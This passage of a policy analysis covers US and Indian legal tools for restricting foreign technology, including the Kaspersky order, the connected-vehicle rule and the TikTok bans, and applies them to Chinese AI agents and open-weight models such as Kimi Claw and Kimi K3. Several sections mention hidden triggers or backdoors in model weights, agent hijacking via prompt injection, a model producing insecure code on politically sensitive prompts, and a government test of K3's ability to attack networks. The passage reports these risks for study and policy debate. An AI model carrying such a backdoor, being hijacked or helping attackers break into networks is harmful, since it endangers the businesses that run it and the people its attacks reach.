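The Kaspersky order named only one company, so Commerce would have needed a new investigation to stop another Russian antivirus maker from offering Americans a similar product. According to the Federal Register notice, each of Commerce's case reviews up to then had examined a single supplier's products.

In January 2025 Commerce used the same authority to restrict a category of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) describes a ban on Chinese and Russian technology in the systems that passenger cars use to communicate with the outside world or to drive themselves. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and most of the hardware ban with model year 2030. Commerce issued the final rule less than 11 months after its first public notice, compared with almost three years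 for Kaspersky, but it gave carmakers much more time to comply.

The rule also puts most of the work on domestic businesses. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) requires carmakers and importers to trace who supplied the relevant software and certify that none of it comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control. They must file this declaration at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year. A false statement can be a crime, and a company can't escape responsibility by deliberately not asking its suppliers.

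A rule that covers a whole category can catch products that nobody considered a threat. In June 2026, Ford asked for permission under the US connected-car rule to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, a China-built model that had been on sale in the United States for years (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026). The car has software installed in China (Bea, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, 2026). The rule also bars carmakers under Chinese control from selling new connected cars, even if they build them in the United States. Commerce refused an exception for Polestar, a Swedish brand in the Chinese Geely group, although Polestar makes one model in South Carolina (Popa, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*, 2026).

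Legislators want to go further, with proposed ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*).

### Applying the two approaches to an AI agent

Washington is now debating whether to use the ICTS authority against Chinese AI. The Kaspersky approach would fit a cloud-hosted agent such as Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw well, because one Chinese company supplies the service and could receive the order. It is harder to apply to OpenClaw, whose clearest link to an adversary, when it runs on a Chinese model, is the model's developer. The current rules also cover technology that an adversary's company "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services", which would probably include an American harness that takes its commands from a model hosted in China.

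A transaction can be covered even if the supplier charges nothing. Some companies asked Commerce to limit "dealing in" technology to financial transactions, but it refused, citing free antivirus services as an example of what this limit would exclude. Receiving a program counts as a transaction, and sending it electronically counts as importing it. Downloading free model weights would therefore seem to be a transaction, although IEEPA's exception for informational materials might protect published weights.

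Running the weights later counts as "use", which the rules also cover. In December 2024 Commerce added end users to its list of parties to a transaction, so a future order could in principle forbid people from running a model at home. Such an order would be very hard to enforce, although Commerce could order American download sites to remove the weights.

The Kaspersky order is a direct precedent for restricting foreign models that are built into domestic products. It banned building Kaspersky's code into other companies' products, including those sold under another brand, because customers might not know what they were running. A similar order against DeepSeek would cover the supplier in Ohio that runs DeepSeek's weights, even if the supplier had no federal contracts. But Commerce would still have to find out which products contained the model. The approach used for vehicles would require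 the Ohio supplier to trace the model and sign a declaration, which would give the supplier a strong reason to find out what its product contains.

The vehicles rule would need rewording to apply to agents. It covers software that runs on the car's own processors, so a close copy would miss a model that runs on a server abroad. It also exempts open-source software, whose human-readable source code is fully available. A model's weights are long lists of numbers, so it is unclear whether they would qualify. If they did, the Ohio supplier could use DeepSeek's model unchanged but might lose the exemption by training it further and keeping the result private, even if the extra training made it safer.

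Another exemption covers software from before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under an adversary's control has altered or maintained it since. This makes sense if the main danger is continuing access. On that view, a fixed set of weights on an American server is less worrying than a hosted model that its provider can change at any time, though the weights could already contain a hidden trigger.

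The rule's timetable would also be a problem, because carmakers confirm their declarations once per model year and a software update alone does not require a new one. The Ohio supplier could switch the AI model behind its agent by changing settings, so its declaration might be wrong the day after filing.

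## TikTok: national bans in India and the United States

Kaspersky had roughly a million customers in the United States when the Commerce Department banned it, and most of them probably gave the program little thought. TikTok had about 200 million users in India in 2020 and more than 170 million in the United States by 2024, many of whom opened it every day. India's ban on TikTok worked within days. Americans still use the app, although Congress passed a law against it and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

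### India's order of June 2020

On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later India's IT ministry ordered 59 Chinese apps blocked, including TikTok and WeChat. India was then TikTok's largest market outside China.

The ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order internet providers, app stores and other online services to block public access to information. The government can do this only on a few grounds, such as national defence, sovereignty or public order. Disobeying an order carries up to seven years in prison. Normally a committee hears from the affected company first, but the ministry used an emergency procedure that allows it to block first and hear the company later. It cited complaints that the apps were sending users' data to servers abroad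 without permission, but it published no technical evidence.

Google and Apple removed TikTok from their Indian stores within about a day of the 2020 ban, and the telecoms department told internet providers to block its traffic. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also complied, so people who already had the app soon saw a notice instead of videos. ByteDance's cooperation made the ban much more effective than removal from the app stores alone. When an Indian court kept TikTok out of the stores for about a week in April 2019 over indecent content, existing users carried on using it. A VPN did not always get round the 2020 ban, because TikTok could recognise an Indian SIM card.

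ByteDance had good reasons to obey because it hoped to return to India and had offices and staff there, unlike DeepSeek in Italy. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021, and ByteDance then laid off most of its Indian employees.

TikTok's users in India could switch to other short-video apps. Instagram launched Reels, its copy of TikTok's format, in India nine days after the order, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. Indian apps such as Moj and Josh attracted some of TikTok's creators, but the American-owned Instagram and YouTube seem to have gained most in the long run. The ban ended India's dependence on a Chinese video app but left the country nearly as dependent on foreign video apps as before.

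### China's complaint and trade law

China's embassy in Delhi protested that India had singled out Chinese apps on vague grounds and abused the security exception in trade law. It said the order probably broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

China's complaint had some basis. The WTO's agreement on services forbids members to treat one member's services worse than another's, and India's list contained only apps with Chinese links. The agreement also forbids a country to limit the number of foreign suppliers in sectors it has promised to open. In 2005, in a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's appeals body held that a complete ban counts as a limit of zero. It is less clear that this second rule helped China, because India made its main commitments in the 1990s, when nobody had an app like TikTok in mind.

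*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) explains that trade agreements also have exceptions that let governments breach the rules to protect privacy or national security, among other aims. Under the services agreement, a country may take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security during a war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia ruled that a country can't simply declare such an emergency. The panel checks that one exists and that the measure has a plausible connection to it. India's defence would have been fairly strong, because it could point to a deadly battle two weeks before its ban. The United States had no comparable event to cite in its dispute over TikTok, though it maintains that no panel may review such claims.

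Scholars disagree about how broadly the exception should apply. Chander cites Neha Mishra, who argues that many cybersecurity measures against foreign suppliers may not qualify, and Ganesh Sitaraman, who defends restrictions on foreign platforms because states have long imposed them.

China does not appear to have brought a formal case against India over the apps. Winning would have gained it little, because India could have stalled by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has not functioned since December 2019. China is also poorly placed to complain. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that China restricts American digital companies while Chinese ones can serve both the Chinese and US markets.

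A ban on named Chinese AI agents would raise the same trade questions. A security test that applied to agents from every country would be easier to defend.

### The US orders of 2020

In August 2020 President Trump issued orders against TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA, the emergency powers law that also underlies Commerce's ICTS authority. Commerce then listed the transactions to be banned. The bans would have required app stores to stop offering the apps, and hosting companies and networks to stop carrying their traffic.

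Two exceptions in IEEPA stood in the way of a ban. A president may not use the law to regulate, directly or indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of informational materials such as films, photographs and publications. Congress added the second exception in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo, and in 1994 extended it to informational materials in any format or medium.

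The government argued that it was regulating business services between companies, not the videos. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington disagreed, because banning the services that carry users' films, photographs and messages would restrict that material at least indirectly. He blocked the download ban in September 2020 and the remaining measures in December. A judge in Philadelphia reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by three TikTok creators.

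After a group of WeChat users sued in San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat order on free speech grounds, hours before it was due to take effect. Many Chinese Americans relied on WeChat to talk to relatives in China, where most of the popular American alternatives don't work. Beeler found serious questions about whether banning their main means of communication violated the First Amendment. The government had general evidence of a threat from China but little evidence that banning WeChat for every American user would address it. Beeler mentioned narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off government devices. The ruling was preliminary, and no court reached a final decision because President Biden revoked the WeChat and TikTok orders in June 2021.

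### The 2024 Act

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. IEEPA's exceptions do not apply to the act.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes how the U.S. ban works. The law prohibits companies, in practice app stores and hosting companies, from providing services to "distribute, maintain, or update" a covered app in the United States. Users face no penalty, as with Kaspersky, but a company that breaks the rule can owe up to $5,000 for each user it served. If Apple or Google had kept serving all 170 million Americans on TikTok, the theoretical maximum would have been $850 billion.

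The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. The president can add other apps from companies under a foreign adversary's control after a public process, if they pose a significant threat to national security. The ban begins 270 days after an app is named or added, unless the owner sells it in a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president must find that it ends the adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship with the old owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The president may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale is making progress.

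TikTok and some of its users sued. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in December 2024 and ruled on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban was due to begin.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

American courts apply two main tests to laws that burden speech. If a law targets a message, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny. If the law is unrelated to the message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show only that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

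The Court assumed without deciding that the Act was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. It applied intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test, because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was unrelated to what people post. TikTok collects a lot of data, including names, photos and notes about people who never installed the app, if a user lets it read the phone's contact list. Chinese laws can require ByteDance to give the government access to data, and the company's engineers in China maintain the algorithm.

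TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get it. The justices deferred instead to Congress's prediction. They also rejected the alternatives TikTok suggested, such as disclosure rules or the security agreement it had been negotiating since 2021, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

The government's second reason was that China could secretly change what Americans see. The Court did not rule on this reason because it found that Congress would have passed the Act for the data reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". He also doubted that the law was neutral about content but thought the law would pass a stricter test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but saw no reason for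 the Court to assume, rather than decide, that the First Amendment applied, since TikTok's selection of videos is expression.

All nine justices upheld the law, but they stressed that the holding was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut itself down the day before the deadline and came back in less than a day, after President-elect Trump promised a reprieve. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days (Sutherland, Benson and Cho, *TikTok*, 2025). The app stores were more cautious, and TikTok was missing from them for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, a law review article.

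Trump issued four more orders, which together delayed enforcement for about a year, although the Act allowed only a single 90-day extension. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google, Oracle and other companies, telling them they could keep working with TikTok without liability. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes the letters as part of a radical theory of presidential power, under which a president could set aside Congress's foreign affairs laws when they are inconvenient.

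Only the Attorney General can bring enforcement cases under the Act, so no one else had an obvious way to force the app stores to comply. Investors in TikTok's competitors still sued in March 2026. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they call the extensions illegal and say a whistleblower has asked to join the case.

### The joint venture

A deal that closed on 22 January 2026 created an American company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, according to Caixin's *TikTok Completes U.S. Spinoff to Keep App Online* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi would together own 45%. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold almost a third, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, below the 20% at which the Act treats an app as controlled by an adversary.

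The dispute is about ByteDance's remaining role. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and some American staff still work for a separate business that ByteDance owns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations*. Trump declared the deal a qualified divestiture. Senator Markey (2026), who opposed the Act, considers the licence exactly the kind of relationship Congress prohibited. The FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, thinks the arrangement could expose the new company to legal liability. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the deal looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

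The joint venture promises to review the source code and retrain the algorithm on American data. Markey points out that TikTok has an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle once thought would take three years to review. If ByteDance sends an urgent security fix, the American company must either install it unchecked or leave users exposed while it looks for hidden changes. A joint venture for a Chinese AI agent would face the same choice each time the developer released new weights, and reviewers can't read weights line by line.

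A 2022 law banned TikTok from federal devices. On 16 July 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) confirmed its earlier advice that the American version no longer poses the risks behind that law. The advice relied on statements in a letter from the joint venture's general counsel. In *Rescission of M-23-13*, issued on 10 August, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies that staff may use TikTok on government devices. The technology blog Techdirt, a longtime critic of the ban, mocked the opinion in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) for changing the meaning of "owned".

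As of December 2026, TikTok remains available in the United States, with a reported 82 million daily users. Some members of Congress still want answers about Chinese influence. The joint venture's security chief was due to testify on 15 September (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*), but the company pulled out. TikTok's representatives will instead attend a House committee's public roundtable on 15 December, according to *The Information* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of an American report.

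### Would the TikTok law fit an AI agent?

The 2024 Act is poorly suited to many Chinese agents, although politicians already compare agents such as Kimi Claw with TikTok. Apart from ByteDance and TikTok, the Act covers only companies whose apps let users create, share and view content and have more than a million monthly users. An agent that reconciles invoices doesn't obviously let users do this. But the Act covers every app that ByteDance operates, which would include its coding agent, Trae.

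Congress could write a new law for agents, and the reasoning in *Garland* would most strongly support applying it to hosted agents. The Court was concerned about an app that reads contact lists, and a hosted agent from a foreign provider may receive payroll records, contracts and passwords. The provider may also be subject to the same Chinese laws as ByteDance. The main difference is scale, since a little-used agent can't collect data on 170 million people as TikTok could.

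This argument is much harder to apply to downloaded weights, because running them sends no data to China. The government would need another reason for a ban, and could cite a flaw in how the software works, such as a hidden trigger or a vulnerability to hijacking. If it instead cited the model's repetition of Beijing's views on Taiwan, it would be objecting to a message, and Gorsuch's opinion suggests that such a ban might fare badly in court.

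### Speech, conduct and published models

An agent's output is partly text, so its users could argue that a ban restricts speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that speech rights cover AI output generally, because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to write, even though a model has no rights of its own. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), partly because nobody decides to communicate the particular words a model produces. Courts have barely begun to settle the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

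The First Amendment would be little help to a foreign developer, because the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the TikTok case that the amendment does not protect foreign organisations' expression abroad. American users have a better claim, since in 1965 the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

The claim gets weaker when an agent acts. When the accountant's agent summarizes the March invoices, its output resembles a report, but when it pays an invoice or deletes a folder, its output is a command, and the law routinely regulates payments and deletions. An appeals court drew a similar line in 2001 in a case about a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what the code does under intermediate scrutiny. By that reasoning, Congress could probably restrict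 remote commands from servers an adversary controls. A complete ban on an agent would be more open to challenge because it would also stop people from using the agent for writing and research.

Published weights may fall under IEEPA's exception for informational materials, because they are information in a file and the exception applies whatever the format. Treasury's sanctions rules offer one way to draw the line, since they generally exclude from the exception materials that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction. A finished set of weights exists before anyone downloads it, while a hosted agent produces each command on request. On this reading, a president could use IEEPA against a Chinese hosted agent more easily than against a Chinese model that anyone can download. No court appears to have decided this question.

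It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Appeals courts held around 2000 that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, since people don't read them and mostly use them to run a machine. But researchers study weights, so a ban on publishing them would restrict some exchange of ideas, even if most people who download them only want a working tool.

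### Popular tools

Dependence on a product gives its users a legal argument as well as political influence. WeChat's users won in court partly because they had no good substitute. TikTok's users lost, but few politicians wanted to be responsible for shutting down an app with 170 million users. Markey opposed the Act because he expected it to do that.

Popularity doesn't always prevent enforcement. India's government removed TikTok even though the app had more users there than in the United States. It had issued the order itself and wanted to enforce it, after a border battle that had angered much of the public. In the United States, Congress passed the ban but left enforcement to a president who didn't want to enforce it.

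It is unclear whether AI agents would be easier or harder to remove than TikTok. People go to TikTok for other people's videos, so they gain little by moving to a rival until the creators move too. An accountant can change agents without persuading anyone else to switch, and a programmer can sometimes change models in the settings. But businesses build models into their own products, and replacing one can take months of testing and lead to higher bills.

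Price may therefore matter more than habit. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint investigation with the Homeland Security Committee, examined American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in consumer products and whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If it does, a ban would immediately raise those companies' costs and give them good reason to lobby for delays like those TikTok received.

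## Kimi Claw and Kimi K3: the US debate over Chinese agents and open-weight models

In July 2026, 179 companies signed a letter lobbying against restrictions on open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. They were reacting to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models, which had increased since Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month. Moonshot is a Beijing company, founded in 2023 and backed by Alibaba.

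Moonshot also runs Kimi Claw, a cloud-hosted agent whose users have to connect to Moonshot's servers. K3 has open weights, so an American company can run it without sending Moonshot anything. A government that wanted to keep both out would need different tools for each.

### Kimi Claw

On 15 February 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, which builds OpenClaw into its consumer website, kimi.com. A user can start an agent with one click and leave it running. The harness and the model both run on Moonshot's infrastructure. The fullest public analysis is *Kimi Claw*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. When IAPS wrote it, hosting was included in a $31-a-month membership.

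An accountant using this version would give Moonshot the invoices and perhaps a login for the bookkeeping service, but not access to the rest of the laptop. A second option, "Bring Your Own Claw", does allow that access. It lets someone who already runs OpenClaw on a personal computer connect it to Moonshot's servers and use Moonshot's models. The harness stays on the laptop, with whatever access its owner has given it, and Moonshot's model chooses the commands.

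IAPS thinks the national security risk from such services could exceed TikTok's if many Americans adopted them. TikTok collects data about a person from one app, while an always-on agent may handle their email, documents and work accounts. The privacy policy for kimi.com names a Singapore company as the provider and doesn't mention China. IAPS considers this little protection, because Chinese law gives the authorities broad powers over Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. The policy also lets Moonshot share user data with affiliates for "internal administration" and keep it for as long as legal obligations require. Many companies' privacy policies have similar clauses, so which government can take advantage of them matters more than the wording.

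The memo's security argument is weaker as a case against Moonshot in particular. IAPS points to malicious skills for OpenClaw and the agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, and worries that one-click setup will expose people who don't understand the risks. An American company that hosted OpenClaw would have the same problems.

IAPS also expects users to become dependent on the service. The model behind Kimi Claw at launch, Kimi K2.5, cost about an eighth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If people connect a cheap agent to all their accounts, a later ban would be unpopular, as it was with TikTok. IAPS gives no figure for Kimi Claw's users and no example of Moonshot passing on their data. Its case is for acting early, while action is still cheap, and it makes four recommendations:

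1. CAISI and the Commerce Department, working with the intelligence agencies, should assess Kimi Claw's data flows and security, with particular attention to Bring Your Own Claw.
2. Federal agencies should warn the public about always-on agents from companies subject to Chinese law.
3. The government should support agents hosted in the United States that can compete on price.
4. It should consider banning OpenClaw and Chinese AI services from federal devices, and from contractors' devices used for federal work.

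None of these would stop a private citizen from using Kimi Claw. The fourth would treat OpenClaw much as Chinese agencies did in March, even if the agent used an American model on an American server.

### Kimi K3 and its licence

Moonshot offered K3 on its own platform from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, which was five times the price of K2.5 but 40% less than Opus 4.6 cost in February. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated K3 as comparable in performance to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business.

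Few users are likely to run K3 on their own hardware. According to SemiAnalysis, the model consists largely of 896 specialised sub-networks, only 16 of which are active at a time. This saves computation, but the whole model must still be held in fast memory, and an office laptop has far too little. Most customers will therefore rent access from a hosting company.

K3's licence lets companies use the model internally for free. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The technology blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has reportedly signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms and sought them with large American ones.

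### Why nobody can recall the weights

A copy of K3 is an ordinary set of files that can run without Moonshot's servers or updates. Moonshot could not switch off a copy in Ohio even if it cooperated fully with American officials.

Downloading the weights takes about three and a half hours over a fast connection of one gigabit per second, and anyone who downloads them can then share the files. The government could order Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot published the weights, to remove them. This would stop downloads from that site but would not affect existing copies, including those on foreign sites.

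The owner can also train the model further, rename it and build it into a product. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), compares such models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. A renamed model inside another company's software is much harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mobile phone tower, and the committees estimate that replacing such a model can take months.

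A ban would also have to define what it covered. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, has already built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

A government can still restrict the use of an open-weight model. A large company would probably delete its copy if keeping it were illegal, because it has auditors and much to lose. A hobbyist or a criminal might not, and the government would rarely find out.

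### What local running removes and what it leaves

When an American firm runs K3 on its own servers, its invoices don't go to China, and Moonshot can't change the model's replies or cut off service. The House committees accept that American hosting makes user data much less likely to go directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Any flaws in the weights remain. Senator Tom Cotton, who wants to ban Chinese models for federal agencies and their contractors, warned in a letter reported by Semafor that the weights might contain backdoors and that audits offer only "limited assurances". Testers can easily miss hidden triggers, so his concern about audits is fair, but he warned only that backdoors are possible.

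The evidence about insecure code is firmer. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites it in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The flaws could be a side effect of training rather than sabotage, and most business software has nothing to do with those subjects. But a company that tested the model only on ordinary tasks would have missed the problem.

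Weak safeguards mostly endanger people outside the firm, such as victims of fraud. Remler notes that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it for help with hacking and scams. The House committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is also true of American open-weight models.

### The US and British test

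The first official test of K3 measured its ability to attack computers. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for hacking, and with the strongest American models.

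In the first part, the testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running commands of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

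| Result on the simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attacks.

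The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. For a criminal choosing a model, the practical gap is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores. Based on this test, *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) put K3 about six months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers have since made progress. The House committees cite an American developer's report in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu) could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

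The joint test did not cover hijacking, hidden triggers or insecure code, so it shows more about what an attacker could do with K3 than about the danger to American businesses that run it. Most of the proposed restrictions target these businesses.

### The accusation of copying

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. He also said the company had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 and had obtained advanced chips through data centres in Thailand. Moonshot denied having distilled K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought that, given the timing, Moonshot had probably not distilled K3 from Fable 5.

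In September, three American security agencies named Moonshot as one of six Chinese companies that had distilled American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Both the agencies and Lambert could be right, since Moonshot may have distilled other American models without K3 owing much to Fable 5.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that companies should take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude goods that infringe American intellectual property. That would probably not work for either Moonshot product, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods and not digital files sent over the internet.

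### What the companies want

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the open letter in full. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and, after some delay, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The letter does not mention China. The signatories argue that open weights reduce costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and give defenders models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but oppose responding with a ban.

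Many of the signatories sell chips, host models or build products on them, so they would lose business under a ban. But some evidence supports their point about defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, it could not get an American closed model to analyse the attack because the request looked like hacking, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead.

Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic said publicly that it had never advocated one. It mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build better models than the United States and use them for military power or repression, which could happen whether or not American businesses use those models. It also fears that powerful models will be misused by attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic therefore wants tighter chip controls,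 action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for the most capable models, open or closed.

This is a good argument against using a business ban to stop hackers, but it doesn't address the risks to the businesses themselves, such as hijacking or insecure code, which concern Remler and the House committees more. *Regulate, Don't Ban* also suggests that Anthropic's position on distillation would indirectly remove its main open-weight competitors. Anthropic says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been the goal.

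### Blacklists and emergency powers

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. The article states that a listing would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence, but Zhipu's experience suggests otherwise. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Remler reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. The list restricts exports to Zhipu, and downloading its models is closer to an import. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop Americans from using Kimi Claw or K3.

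Sanctions under an IEEPA emergency could do more. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies found guilty of stealing through distillation. A House bill described in Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would have the government consider such sanctions. If Treasury prohibited all dealings with Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for Kimi Claw, and a cloud company could not sign the agreement that K3's licence requires.

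A free download is harder to restrict because IEEPA's exception for informational materials might protect it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by Slashdot, considers a ban on open models "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available. A ban could not remove every copy, but sanctions could still keep large American hosts from offering K3.

### An ICTS order

Remler sees the ICTS authority as a way to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese providers. An order naming Moonshot, like the one against Kaspersky, would cover both versions of Kimi Claw. Moonshot might ignore the order, but doing so could jeopardize the revenue it wants from American cloud companies and any plan to sell shares to the public.

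K3's licence has made such an order easier to apply, a change Interconnected sums up as "With revenue comes regulability." Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot, and Harrell thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit that. Under K3's licence, a host that has to sign a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with the company.

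An order against the hosts would cut most American users off from K3, because few can run it themselves. Companies with enough hardware could keep running it, and users of smaller Chinese models could still run them on a single office server.

### Duties on hosts and coding tools

Remler opposes an immediate ban and proposes three steps instead. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results. It would then work with American developers on security standards, mainly for cloud companies, coding platforms, harness makers and business software suppliers. Finally, it would impose restrictions under the ICTS authority, using the test results to define which models, developers and uses they covered. An earlier report, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), called for testing guidance for cloud companies and a public assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

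Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Its documentation now leaves safety checks to customers for models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones. NIST can't make standards binding, but its guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice, is now a condition of defence contracts. Remler thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing at CAISI.

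Such duties would work well for K3 when an American company hosts it or builds it into a coding tool. They would not affect Kimi Claw, because Moonshot hosts it directly.

Remler expects that no Chinese model "would come close" to meeting the standards. This seems too confident, at least on hijacking, since CAISI's prepared attacks failed to hijack GLM-5.2. But Remler would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which would count against almost any Chinese model because developers there have to meet their government's content rules. Including ideology would also make a restriction harder to defend in court than one based only on security flaws.

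### Disclosure and informal pressure

In November, officials from the Treasury and the White House were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says they wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

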